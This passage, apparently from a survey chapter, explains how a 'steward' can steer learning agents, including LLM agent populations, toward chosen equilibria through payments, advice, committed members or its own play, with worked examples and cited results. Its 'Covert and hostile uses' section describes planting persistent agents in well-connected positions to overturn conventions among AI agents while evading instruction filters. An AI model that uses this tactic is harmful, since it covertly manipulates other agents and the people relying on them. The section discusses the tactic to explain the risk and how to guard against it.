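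All the learners in these experiments used CFR+, a popular algorithm for poker. The steward also adjusted the bonus to the current distance from the target instead of fixing it in advance. The results are encouraging for learners of this kind, but the experiments don't test the hostile behaviour that the theorem covers.

### Advice for targets that involve chance

Payments alone can't always bring agents to a mixed equilibrium, in which they choose at random. Suppose two delivery firms each pick one of two roads. If they pick the same road, each firm gets 1 and a resident loses 10. Otherwise, each firm gets −1 and the resident loses nothing. The equilibrium with the highest total payoff is for each firm to choose at random, which gives an average total of −5. If the firms always share a road, the total is −8.

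Without advice, the firms can prevent the steward from reaching the mixed equilibrium. They can do this with no regret by playing an equilibrium of the game with payments in every round, choosing one without randomness whenever it exists. To stop them from sharing a road, the steward would have to keep offering payments of at least 2 and would have to pay some of them round after round.

The steward can give advice by tossing a separate coin for each firm and privately recommending a road. A firm that has received its advice still thinks the other firm is equally likely to take either road, so it gains nothing by disobeying. In the larger game that includes the advice, "follow the advice" is a single strategy without randomness, so the steward can apply the payment rule to it.

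Zhang and colleagues show that this works for any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a way of giving advice such that no agent gains by disobeying if the others obey. The steward's advice may draw on information that the agents don't have. The agents' regret must then be low compared with any fixed way of responding to the advice, not just any fixed action. Advice also makes the game larger. Zhang and colleagues limit the growth by having the steward stop giving advice once two agents have disobeyed, but a game with ten endings could still grow to have up to about a thousand.

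### Finding the best equilibrium along the way

The steward may know what it values without knowing which equilibrium is best. It could work out the answer first, but this can take a lot of computation in a large game. Zhang and colleagues also give a method that searches for the best equilibrium while steering. The steward runs a no-regret algorithm of its own to choose the advice, and scores each possible way of advising by

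(value to the steward)/*λ* − (agents' total gain from disobeying).

The agents' behaviour shows which kinds of disobedience to include in the second term. The number *λ* sets how heavily the steward penalizes advice that agents would rather ignore.

The prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows why *λ* must be large enough. Suppose the steward values the two agents' total payoff.

| Advice | Total payoff | Gain from disobeying | Score if *λ* = 1/2 | Score if *λ* = 2 |
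|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| One cooperates | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

With *λ* = 1/2, the steward recommends cooperation, which the agents won't sustain without lasting payments. With any *λ* above 1, it recommends mutual defection, the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, recommending that both agents hunt the stag gets the highest score for every *λ*, because it gives the largest total payoff and no agent gains by disobeying.

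The steward doesn't know in advance how large *λ* must be, so it uses a larger value for longer runs. The gap, the average payment and the shortfall from the best equilibrium's value then all fall as *T*^(−1/6). Halving them takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times as many when the steward knows the target from the start.

This method works if the game is one-shot or the steward sees the agents' whole plans. Zhang and colleagues left open whether it could work in games with several moves when the steward sees only the moves actually played. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, showed that it can, for a slightly narrower class of equilibria, even if the steward doesn't know the payoffs at first. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap and the shortfall fall as *T*^(−1/4) and the average payment as *T*^(−1/8). Yorulmaz and Başar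 assume that agents have low regret within each context the steward labels, such as the rounds it uses to learn about the payoffs and those it uses to steer.

They also tested the method on a stag hunt whose threshold is two thirds, as in the version used here. The agents learned to follow the advice almost at once. But the steward's first recommendations were nearly random, so the agents' probabilities of hunting at first moved towards one half, then rose towards one as the advice improved. Without steering, a pair that hunted half the time would have ended up gathering. Agents that started out hunting often hunted less for a while, because the steward was searching for the target during the run.

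### When the assumptions fail

Zhang and colleagues assume that the steward knows the payoffs, but in one-shot games their rule needs only the target and the range of payoffs. A steward who is unsure of the exact payoffs can therefore promise a generous payment. Suppose the steward thinks two gatherers earn 2 each, but they actually earn 3. Promising 2.1 to a lone hunter would leave both gathering. A promise of 5 would still move them to hunting, and the steward would pay the extra only while some agents hunt alone.

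A more serious mistake is to choose a target that isn't an equilibrium, such as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because payments then have to continue. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) studied two investors who don't know whether conditions are good. They found that shrinking payments can't always lead the investors to the steward's chosen actions, even if the steward also controls what they learn about conditions.

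Lasting payments may still be worthwhile. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the steward weigh the value of an outcome against what it pays, and worked out the best long-run balance it can achieve against no-regret agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation costs the steward 2 per pair per round, it should keep paying if it values the change to cooperation at more than that.

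Some agents' regret may never shrink to zero, and the mixed results in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* leave this possibility open for language models. Suppose each agent's average regret stays at 0.05 points per round in the stag hunt. With the promise of 3, each agent still hunts at least 95% of the time, because it loses 1 point every round it gathers. If the promise were 2.1 with a bonus of 0.1, the same regret would allow each agent to gather up to half the time. A steward who doubts that regret will vanish should therefore make following the target clearly better than deviating from it.

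The steward must also keep its promises, which can require a large reserve. Over a million rounds with the promise of 3, an agent may gather in up to 8,000 rounds without exceeding its regret limit, and the steward would then owe that agent's partner up to 24,000 points. These rounds could all come near the start. If the steward runs out of money, lone hunters earn 0 and learn to gather again. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe reliability as the outsider's only source of power, and it matters just as much here.

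Low regret also rules out agents that deliberately behave badly now in order to get more later. Suppose the steward pays each hunter a bonus of twice the recent share of rounds off target, and one agent's partner always hunts. If the agent hunts every time too, it earns 5. If it gathers a quarter of the time, the bonus is 0.5 and it earns an average of

¼ × 4 + ¾ × 5.5 = 5.125.

This agent has an average regret of 0.375, because hunting throughout would have earned 5.5 if the bonus had stayed the same. But hunting throughout would have made the bonus disappear, so the agent does better by having regret. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) describes a similar trade-off, in which a steward that learns efficiently from agents' behaviour may give them perverse long-term incentives. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the agent can also misreport its private information to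 gain later rewards. Fixing the bonus in advance, as the one-shot theorem requires, removes this particular opportunity.

Agents may also pay one another. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, found that the owners of no-regret programs often gain by letting them do so. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors get 1/3 each. One player can raise its payoff to almost 5/3 by paying the other slightly more than 1/3 to cooperate. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, payments between bidders can leave the seller with almost no revenue.

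The same tactic can let the agents profit from the steward's promise. Suppose a hunter pays its partner slightly more than 1 to gather. Without the payment, the partner would earn only 1 more by hunting than by gathering, so it now prefers to gather. If the steward has promised *q* to a lone hunter, the hunter keeps almost *q* − 1, compared with 5 if both hunt. The scheme is profitable whenever *q* is much above 6, but would lose money with a promise of 3. Both agents can follow it without any regret, because the side payment has changed the game. The rule for games with several moves is more vulnerable to this scheme, because its large promise grows with the length of the run.

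## Using advice, committed members or the steward's own play

A steward with no money to spend can still recommend an action, bring in members who always take that action, or join the game and use its own moves to teach the others to respond as it wants. None of these methods changes the game's payoffs.

### Advice that only some agents follow

Balcan and colleagues modelled a public service advertising campaign. The steward recommends an action to every agent. Each agent independently follows the advice with probability *α* and sticks to it for a while. The rest respond selfishly until none of them can gain by changing actions. Then the campaign wears off, and all agents, including those who followed the advice, act selfishly until they reach an equilibrium.

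Suppose 100 agents share a route that costs 100 in total, while a second route, which costs 1 in total, is empty. The users of a route split its cost equally, so each agent pays 1. An agent who moved alone would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move. If five agents follow the steward's advice and take the cheap route, each of the other 95 pays 100/95, or about 1.05, by staying and would pay only 1/6 by switching. They all switch, and everyone then pays 0.01. Nobody goes back when the campaign ends, because a lone user of the old route would pay the full 100.

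One follower would be enough here. If each agent follows the advice with 5% probability, at least one does so 99.4% of the time.

Other cases need more followers. Suppose 100 commuters can each drive at a cost of 1 or share a bus that costs 10 in total. Taking the bus is cheaper than driving only when at least ten people already ride it. If each commuter follows the advice to take the bus with probability 5%, at least ten follow it only about 3% of the time, but at 20% at least ten almost always do. Until enough people ride, followers pay more than drivers. With five people on the bus, each pays 2.

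For cost-sharing games on any network of routes, Balcan and colleagues proved that the expected final cost is at most of order (log *n*)/*α* times the lowest possible, where *n* is the number of agents. The factor 1/*α* arises because an agent who considers the recommended route can expect about a share *α* of its intended users to be there already. The logarithm limits what selfish moves can undo after the campaign. For each route with cost *c* and *x* users, define

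*c*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*x*).

Every selfish move lowers the sum of these quantities over all routes. The sum is at least the total cost and, with 100 agents, at most about 5.2 times the total cost. The total cost therefore can't rise above about 5.2 times its level at the end of the campaign. This guarantee doesn't rule out failure in the bus example, since everyone driving costs only ten times as much as everyone riding.

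Random experimentation is a poor substitute for advice in such games. A proof by Balcan and colleagues implies that if each commuter also had 99 private options that cost 1 each, it would take more than 3.6 million moves on average for ten people to end up on the bus by chance.

A small share of followers can also be enough in covering games, the subject of *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information*. Suppose a central sensor can watch 100 areas, and each of 100 outer sensors can watch one of them. A sensor has a cost of 0.5 if it is on. If it is off, it has a cost of 1 for every area within its reach that no sensor watches. In one equilibrium, all the outer sensors are on and the central sensor is off, for a total cost of 50. If five outer sensors follow advice to switch off, the central sensor would have a cost of 5 if it stayed off, so it switches on.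 The remaining outer sensors then switch off, and the total cost falls to 0.5.

In a consensus game, each agent loses 1 for every neighbour who makes a different choice, and a majority must follow the advice for it to work reliably. If more than half of the agents follow it and everyone has many neighbours, followers almost certainly outnumber the others in every neighbourhood. With 1,000 agents, the proof requires about 111 neighbours each if 75% follow the advice, and about 691 if 60% do. If fewer than half follow it, the advice may achieve nothing. For example, if two countries use different units of measurement and trade mostly at home, each would keep its own units, and anyone who had followed the advice to switch would change back.

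The threshold is one half because both choices are equally good. In a large, well-mixed population, the same reasoning gives a threshold of two thirds for the stag hunt and one third for moving to the new technology in the lock-in game.

Advice fails in some job-scheduling games. Suppose each of 100 jobs takes 0.01 hours on its own machine and 1 hour on any other, and a job finishes only when its machine has done all its work. If two jobs are on each other's machines, each finishes in 1 hour. If only one moved to its own machine, it would share that machine with the other job and finish in 1.01 hours, so neither moves, even if the other 98 jobs all follow the steward's advice.

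| Type of game | Share that must follow | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the cost of routes | Any fixed share *α* | Expected cost of order (log *n*)/*α* times the lowest possible |
| Covering areas | Any fixed share | Cost of order log *n* times the lowest, or a constant multiple if only two agents can cover each area |
| Matching all neighbours | More than half, if everyone has many neighbours | Almost certainly the best outcome |
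| Matching some neighbours and differing from others | More than half, if everyone has many neighbours | Almost certainly a constant multiple of the lowest cost |
| Assigning jobs to machines | Even all but two may be too few | None |

The four-step model doesn't explain why a selfish agent would follow the advice. In a later version, Balcan and colleagues let each agent switch repeatedly between the advice and its best selfish move, and slowly adjust how often it does each. The results for consensus games then hold on any network, as long as agents follow the advice more than half the time. Whether agents learn to trust the advice depends on when they check their costs. An agent that checks straight after moving will always find the selfish move at least as good, but one that waits until just before its next move may find that the advice did better, because others have followed it by then.

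### Members who never switch

In the stag hunt, gatherers who know how many members hunt will join in only if more than two thirds already do. If nobody else hunts yet, committed hunters must therefore make up more than two thirds of the population.

Changing a pure convention, such as which of two equally good names to use for something, takes fewer committed members. Members who knew what share of the population used each name would switch once half used the new one. In practice the critical share can be much lower, because people and programs often base their choice on a few recent encounters.

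Suppose each ordinary member remembers its last five partners and chooses the best reply to them. If 25% of the population always uses the new name, then at any time about 10% of the ordinary members will have met at least three new-name users among their last five partners. These members switch too, so the others meet the new name more often and more of them switch in turn. In a large population, the new name keeps spreading this way whenever the committed share is above about 17%. In the stag hunt, a member chooses to hunt only if at least four of its last five partners hunted, so the critical share is higher, at about 40%.

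| Change | Critical share if members know the true shares | Critical share if they go by their last five partners |
|---|---|---|
| From gathering to hunting | 67% | 40% |
| From one name to an equally good one | 50% | 17% |
| From the old technology to the new | 33% | 3% |

Exploration has a similar effect. Among Q-learners with a temperature of 0.2, committed hunters can start a lasting shift once they make up about 47% of the population. A steward can't apply the threshold measured for a naming convention to a choice in which those who switch early get lower payoffs.

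### Experiments with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested critical mass with people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They paid 10 groups of 20 participants to agree on a linguistic norm (Annenberg School for Communication, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*), then introduced confederates. They varied the share of confederates between conditions and let everyone in a group meet everyone else.

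Confederates consistently overturned the established norm once they made up about 25% of the group, whereas classical stability analysis would require 51%, according to the researchers' article in Atlas of Science, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*. One person was about 5% of a group, so the experiment could not locate the threshold very precisely.

The critical mass can be well above or below 25%. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites theoretical models in which it ranges from 10% to 40%, and studies of real societies that suggest 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership and as little as 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes. A steward may be able to estimate the tipping point for a particular population. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention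 Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

### Experiments with language models

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They created populations of 24 agents (48 for one model), each running one of four models from the Llama and Claude families. In every round, two randomly selected agents each chose one of two names. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, or three in the larger population. The researchers started each population with everyone using the same name, then added agents that always used the other name.

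The critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67% (16 in 24). In one model, the population abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

The range is so wide because the models treated the two names differently even though both had the same payoff. After one successful match, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated the name over 99% of the time, and after one failure it switched 97% of the time. It showed no preference between the names at this stage. After two failures, however, it chose M 85% of the time following one history, but chose Q only 45% of the time following the same history with the names swapped. Over many meetings, this asymmetry made M much harder to replace. A steward would not have found it by testing single agents without any history.

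The outcome also depends on population size. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who found that above a certain size, populations with the same starting conditions never reach a particular one of the two conventions, even when that convention is also a stable equilibrium. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A trial with 24 agents may therefore mislead a steward about a population of thousands.

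Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, extended the test to 10,000 agents on networks. Querying a language model for every interaction would have cost too much, so they used choice probabilities that Flint's group had extracted from four models for every possible memory. On a network where a few agents had far more connections than the rest, the critical mass of committed agents depended strongly on their position in the network.

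| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass | Mean critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 9% |
| Random positions | 16% | 21% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 37% |

The median and mean in the first row differ because a minority of cases were much harder to tip. Some established conventions changed only when at least 95% of the population was committed to the alternative. With random placement, most of the models were easier to tip on networks than in a fully mixed population, so the earlier experiments may overstate how robust conventions are.

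Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models in these experiments might just be reproducing published experiments from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agreed that more work was needed. The critical masses count against the simplest version of the objection, because a model that copied the published human result should tip near 25%, not at 2% or 67%.

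The other criticism is that the results may not carry over to people or to other models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with twelve smaller open-weight models, again in groups of 24. He found a critical mass for seven of them, all outside the human range, which he gives as 21–25%. Two tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more. In two other models, even 40% was too few, and two never formed a convention. The two that tipped at 20% hardly differ from people, since 20% and 21% of 24 agents both come to about five, but the spread among the rest is harder to dismiss.

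Bin Tareaf's agents negotiated their conventions, but his first setup hid this by showing every agent the same list of names in the same order. Five models agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name listed. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, they still converged on one name but took longer. Ashery and colleagues had already randomized the order, so their results don't have this flaw.

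None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The thresholds differ so much between models that a steward would have to measure the critical mass for the agents in use, and measure it again after every change of model.

### Steering learners by playing against them

A steward who is itself a player can influence a learner through its own moves. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, worked out when this gives the steward full control. Their learners choose the probabilities *x*ₐ that maximize

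Σₐ *x*ₐ*U*ₐ − *h*(*x*),

where *U*ₐ is the total that action *a* would have earned so far, and *h* is a penalty that usually discourages relying on only a few actions. Replicator dynamics and exponential weights both belong to this family. Such learners treat their payoffs as given and ignore the effect of their own choices on the steward.

A learner is controllable if the steward can bring it from any mixed strategy to any other. Here a mixed strategy is one that gives every action some probability, however small. With one learner, this is possible exactly when two conditions hold:

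- The steward has a strategy that uses all its own actions and leaves the learner indifferent between all of the learner's actions.
- By varying its strategy, the steward can change the payoff differences between the learner's *n* actions in all *n* − 1 independent directions.

The stag hunt meets both conditions. If the steward hunts with probability 2/3, the learner earns the same from hunting and gathering. A higher probability pushes the learner towards hunting, and a lower one towards gathering.

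Suppose a replicator learner starts out hunting 1% of the time and the steward always hunts. The learner hunts two thirds of the time after about 5.3 units of time and 99% of the time after 9.2. The steward would have earned about 2 per unit if it had kept gathering. By hunting, it at first falls up to 5.9 points behind that total, but it catches up after about 7.6 units and then earns nearly 3 more per unit than it would have by gathering.

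The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition. Defecting earns the learner 1 more than cooperating whatever the steward does, so the learner always drifts towards defection. The steward can't change this by rewarding cooperation in later rounds, because the learner doesn't connect the steward's later moves with its own earlier ones.

A small change in payoffs can also remove control. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the steward can leave the learner indifferent by playing each action a third of the time, and can then steer it to any mixture. Zhang, Du and Dong changed one payoff, giving the learner 3 when both players choose scissors. The only strategy that now leaves the learner indifferent never uses paper, so the first condition fails. Under replicator dynamics, the quantity

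(probability of paper × probability of scissors) ÷ (probability of rock)²

then never falls, whatever the steward plays. A learner that starts with equal probabilities can't reach 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, because the quantity would have to fall from 1 to 1/4.

With several learners, Zhang, Du and Dong give conditions that are sufficient but may not be necessary. One set requires that a single strategy of the steward leave every learner indifferent, whatever the other learners do. It also requires that the steward be able to reach every direction of change by combining moves in different orders, as a driver moves a car sideways into a parking space by going back and forth.

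A population playing the stag hunt doesn't meet this condition, because the learners also respond to one another. Suppose each of two learners meets the steward half the time and the other learner half the time. If neither learner hunts, gathering yields 1/2 more than hunting on average, even when the steward always hunts. For hunting to yield more, the steward would have to account for more than two thirds of each learner's encounters, the same threshold as for committed members.

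The theorem is far from a practical method. It proves that a path exists but doesn't give the path's length or how much the steward must give up to follow it. To follow the path, the steward must know the payoffs, the learning rule and the learner's current strategy, and the model assumes continuous time without noise. The learner may also not stay at the target. To hold a stag-hunt learner at 50% hunting, for example, the steward would have to keep hunting exactly two thirds of the time. Zhang, Du and Dong also cite a result that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast method can find a near-optimal strategy against some common no-regret learners. That result concerns the steward's own payoff, but a steward who wants to give up little while steering faces a similar problem.

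### Covert and hostile uses

Taxes and subsidies usually leave a record, whereas a committed member may look like any other participant with firm habits. Passaro and colleagues point out that an attacker could use committed members against a population of AI agents by placing persistent agents in well-connected positions, without tampering with the agents or their messages. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would therefore find none. Zhang, Du and Dong give the example of a trader who steers rival pricing programs to prices that suit the trader.

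A steward who accepts the earlier case for consent and disclosure can use most of these methods openly. Advice has to be public to work, and hunters who announce that they will always hunt are more useful partners than those who might change their minds. Secrecy matters more for a pure convention, since people may resist a new norm once they learn that someone planted its supporters. A steward whose plan would fail if people knew about it has a reason to reconsider the plan.

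The same mathematics applies to a hostile minority, whose chances may be better or worse than the steward's. In the stag hunt its chances are much better, because committed gatherers can destroy hunting with half the share that committed hunters need to establish it. If members base their choices on their last five partners, gatherers need only 3%, while hunters need 40%. Sabotage also requires less sacrifice, because a gatherer among hunters gives up 1 per round, compared with 2 for a hunter among gatherers.

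The lock-in game reverses these thresholds, so a new technology is hard to dislodge once everyone uses it. The two-route example is more extreme. One follower is enough to bring 100 agents to the cheap route, but a hostile adviser would need all 100 to follow to move them back to the expensive one. This section's methods are therefore safest where the target is also risk-dominant.

Where it isn't, a platform can make a takeover harder by limiting how many accounts one party controls and how many others each account can reach. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, spreading connections more evenly across the network raised the median critical mass for committed agents in the best-connected positions from 2.6% to 6.4%, which is still a small minority. When the committed agents were placed at random, the more even network made most of the models easier to tip. Limiting connections therefore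 can't replace measuring how many committed agents it would take to overturn the conventions that matter.

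## Steering agents whose preferences or learning rules are unknown

A steward may not know what the agents want or how they adapt, and these two problems need different responses. If a gatherer doesn't switch when a steward offers to pay it for hunting, it may value gathering more than the steward thought, in which case the steward should offer more. Or it may be slow to learn, in which case the steward should wait.

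### Finding out what agents want by paying them

Raising a payment until an agent switches actions can fail to measure its preference if the agent learns from its whole history. Suppose payments made one action better by 1 for 500 rounds, then the other better by 1 for the next 500, and the agent always chose the better one. It has earned 500 more than it would have by always choosing the same action, so its regret is −500. It could now choose the worse action for another 500 rounds and still have no regret. A steward who watched only those rounds would wrongly conclude that the agent preferred that action.

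In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the steward play against the agent, which tries to earn as much as it can while the steward tries to keep those earnings down. The steward splits a fixed total of promised payments among the agent's possible actions. After each round, it lowers the promise for the action the agent took and raises the others.

In a stag hunt where its partner always gathers, an agent earns 0 by hunting and 2 by gathering. The steward doesn't know these payoffs and starts by promising 5 for either action. The agent gathers, so the steward raises the promise for hunting and lowers the one for gathering. Once the promise for hunting is more than 2 higher, the agent has reason to hunt, and the steward starts shifting the promises back. The promises may swing widely if the agent reacts late, but their averages settle at 6 for hunting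 and 4 for gathering. At those values, either action brings the agent 6 in total, so the difference between the promises shows that the agent values gathering 2 more than hunting.

The average promises must settle at 6 for hunting and 4 for gathering. Fixed promises of 6 and 4 would have limited the agent to 6 per round, and in the long run the steward's rule does almost as well as any fixed promises. If the average promise for hunting were 6.5, an agent that always hunted would have earned 6.5 per round, so an agent earning only 6 would have a regret of 0.5 per round. If the hunting average were 5.5, the gathering average would be 4.5, and the agent would have the same regret for not always gathering. This argument requires only that the agent have low regret. The error in each average is at most the sum of the agent's and the steward's average regrets, so with typical algorithms, halving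 the error takes four times as many rounds.

With several agents, the steward studies one at a time. It sends each of the others a private signal naming an action and pays them well for obeying, while the agent under study gets a neutral signal. The method requires each agent to have low regret for each signal separately, so that low regret in earlier rounds doesn't leave an agent free to behave arbitrarily while the steward is studying it. The steward repeats the procedure for each agent and every combination of the others' actions. That takes four blocks of rounds for the two-player stag hunt, but 5,120 for ten agents with two actions each. Zhang and colleagues prove that any method that has to learn the whole game faces this kind of growth.

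Learning is also expensive for the steward. At the balance point, the agent takes each action about half the time and collects an average of 5 per round from the steward. Its partner receives 10 per round for obeying the signal because the method pays twice the range of payoffs. The steward therefore spends about 15 per round on a pair that could earn at most 10 by hunting together.

Payments let the steward learn only how an agent compares its own actions, so it can't use them to distinguish the stag hunt from the lock-in game or to determine which equilibrium is better for the agents. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the steward its own measure of how good each outcome is.

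After the learning stage, the steward calculates which combination of advice and payments would give it the most value after subtracting what it pays, and steers the agents there. It adds at least twice the estimation error to the payment for following advice, so that agents have no incentive to deviate even if its estimate is too low. The steward's average shortfall over *T* rounds, compared with the best long-run result it could get if it knew the payoffs, shrinks as *T*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The general rule for known payoffs has the same rate, but not knowing the payoffs multiplies the shortfall by a factor that grows with the size of the game.

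A steward whose target is fixed and already an equilibrium can often promise generous payments without first learning the agents' preferences. Learning them is more useful when the choice of target depends on them, or when the payments have to continue and overpaying would be costly.

### Setting prices while estimating preferences

Other researchers have studied agents who choose an amount, such as how much electricity to use. Suppose a household's ideal use is 8 units, and using *x* units causes it inconvenience worth (*x* − 8)²/2. To get the household to use 5 units, the steward charges it *p* for each unit above 5 and pays it *p* for each unit below. The household's best choice is then *x* = 8 − *p*, so a rate of *p* = 3 brings its use to 5.

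The steward doesn't know the ideal, but it can assume that the household's marginal cost at *x* units of use has the form *ax* + *b*. The household does best where its marginal cost and the rate add to zero. If it uses 7 units at a rate of 1 and 6 units at a rate of 2, then 7*a* + *b* = −1 and 6*a* + *b* = −2. So *a* = 1 and *b* = −8, which gives a rate of 3 for the target of 5. With noisy data, the steward needs many such observations and fits the line by least squares.

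A steward who always charged the rate it currently thought best would soon see almost the same response every time and learn little more. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore has the steward try random rates when its data are too uninformative and charge its best estimate otherwise. In this first version, each agent's cost depends only on its own choice, and each agent immediately picks its best response.

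Their later paper, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), covers agents that affect one another and uses fewer random trials. The number of trials over *t* rounds grows as √*t* log *t*, compared with *t*^(2/3) log *t* in the earlier method. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, the share of rounds spent on trials falls by a factor of nearly seven, compared with about three before. The sum of squared losses, measured against a steward who knows the preferences, also grows no faster than √*t* log *t*. Because the losses are squared, this implies only that the ordinary average loss shrinks at about *t*^(−1/4).

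The steward in this model sees every agent's response, but the record of incentives it uses for estimation may contain errors, as when a separate statistical agency does the estimating. Estimation is harder when the disturbance affects the agents' behaviour itself, which biases ordinary least squares. The steward can then issue the same incentive three times and combine the separate responses so that their independent errors cancel out, and the rates stay the same.

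The proof makes more restrictive assumptions about the agents. It assumes that they reach equilibrium in every round before the steward changes anything, and that each set of incentives has only one equilibrium. This leaves the steward no learning process to steer, and the agents can't get stuck in a bad equilibrium, so the result doesn't apply to the stag hunt or the lock-in game. The result solves the problem of finding the right permanent rule when preferences are private.

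*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to cases where actions change a shared state, such as the level of pollution across several countries. The steward knows how the state responds to actions but not what the agents care about. Each season it sets incentives, sees a noisy record of what happened, and updates its estimates of the agents' preferences. The average loss approaches zero, as does the average net payment, so taxes and subsidies balance in the long run. The result again requires the agents to play the single equilibrium of each season.

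With the best schedule of random trials, the bound on the average loss after *H* seasons falls at roughly *H*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), where *n* is the number of variables that describe the state. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many seasons with one variable, but about 2,000 times as many with five. The actual loss may be much lower than the bound, but a regulator with annual seasons could hardly rely on the guarantee.

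### Steering when the learning rule is unknown

In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, the steward knows the payoffs but not how the agents learn. The agents are Markovian, meaning that their next strategy depends only on their current strategy and current rewards, including any payments. Replicator learners are one example. Huang and colleagues chose this class because people often rely too much on recent experience, whereas keeping regret low usually requires careful use of the whole history.

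The steward has a list of candidate learning rules that includes the true one. It can simulate every candidate as often as it likes, but it can steer the real agents only once, for a limited number of steps, and can't reset them. It looks for a strategy that does well on average across the candidates, where the score is

*β* × (value of the agents' final behaviour) − (total payments),

and a larger *β* puts more weight on reaching the target.

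The steward needs a memory even though the agents have none. Suppose two learners currently hunt 30% of the time, and a small payment will bring them to the target by the deadline only if they learn quickly. Their current behaviour doesn't show how quickly they learn, so the steward can only infer this from their past responses to payments. If it has a short list of candidate models of the agents, it can summarize the history as a probability for each one.

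Huang and colleagues tested this on the stag hunt with the same payoffs used here. The learners' speed varied randomly from step to step, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0. One step at a speed of 0.7 would be about 1.6 times as likely if the average were 0.7 than if it were 1.0, and ten such steps would be almost 150 times as likely. The steward had 500 steps, and a run succeeded if the final outcome was within 0.01 of the best possible score.

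| Steward's strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: total payment | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adapts to what it observes | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Mistaking slow learners for fast ones is by far the worst error. The adaptive strategy cut payments by about a quarter when the learners were fast, but it failed more often than the cautious strategy when they were slow. If both speeds are equally likely, always assuming slow learners costs about 13% more and almost never fails. A steward who cares mainly about getting past a threshold could reasonably prefer to assume slow learners.

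When there are many candidate rules, tracking a probability for each becomes impractical, so Huang and colleagues split the run in two. The steward first chooses the payments that best reveal which rule is true, then acts as if its best guess were correct. They tested this on ten agents who each chose between two actions. The steward gained only if all ten chose the first. Each agent began by choosing it a third of the time, and at that rate all ten would choose it together about once in 59,000 rounds.

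Each of the ten agents was one of three types, which made 59,049 possible combinations. Normal agents learned at a steady speed. The two "avaricious" types slowed down when their payment rose above a threshold, which was low for one type and high for the other. Below its threshold an avaricious agent behaves exactly like a normal one, so the steward has to pay more than the threshold to tell them apart. With well-chosen payments, the steward identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, compared with more than 300 of the 500 available steps when payments were random. In the three combinations that Huang and colleagues tested in full, the steward then did about as well as one who had known the types from the start.

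In another test, the agents were neural networks with thousands of parameters that played a stag hunt on a grid. The steward saw only their recent moves, not their strategies, and still learned to get them to hunt the stag.

The steward's list of candidate learning rules has to include the true rule or something close to it. If the learners' average speed were 0.4 and the steward considered only 0.7 and 1.0, it would become almost certain of 0.7 and pay too little, and more data would only increase its confidence. A steward should include very slow learners among the candidates and check the best candidate's predictions against what the agents do next.

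### Stewards that learn by training

A designer can train a neural network to act as the steward instead of working out a strategy from theory. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) does this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated participants learn to respond to a fixed steward. In the outer loop, the steward changes its strategy to improve its total result over the whole time the participants are learning.

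They built two versions. The first calculates how a small change in the steward's strategy would affect every later step of the participants' learning, which requires access to their learning rule. The second treats the participants as a black box. It runs the inner loop many times with slightly different stewards and moves towards those that did well. In tests on small games, this took 256 inner loops of 50 learning steps for each of 10,000 updates, or 128 million learning steps. A steward can do this with simulated agents but not with a real population.

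Both versions matched the best standard strategy in 11 of 12 simple two-player games and beat it in the prisoner's dilemma. Balaguer and colleagues also trained the first version to divide a common fund like the one in the Democratic AI experiments, then tested it on 236 groups of people. It produced higher total welfare than the four rules they compared it with. The evidence from people is weaker than 236 groups would normally provide, because the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses after participants dropped out and random choices replaced theirs.

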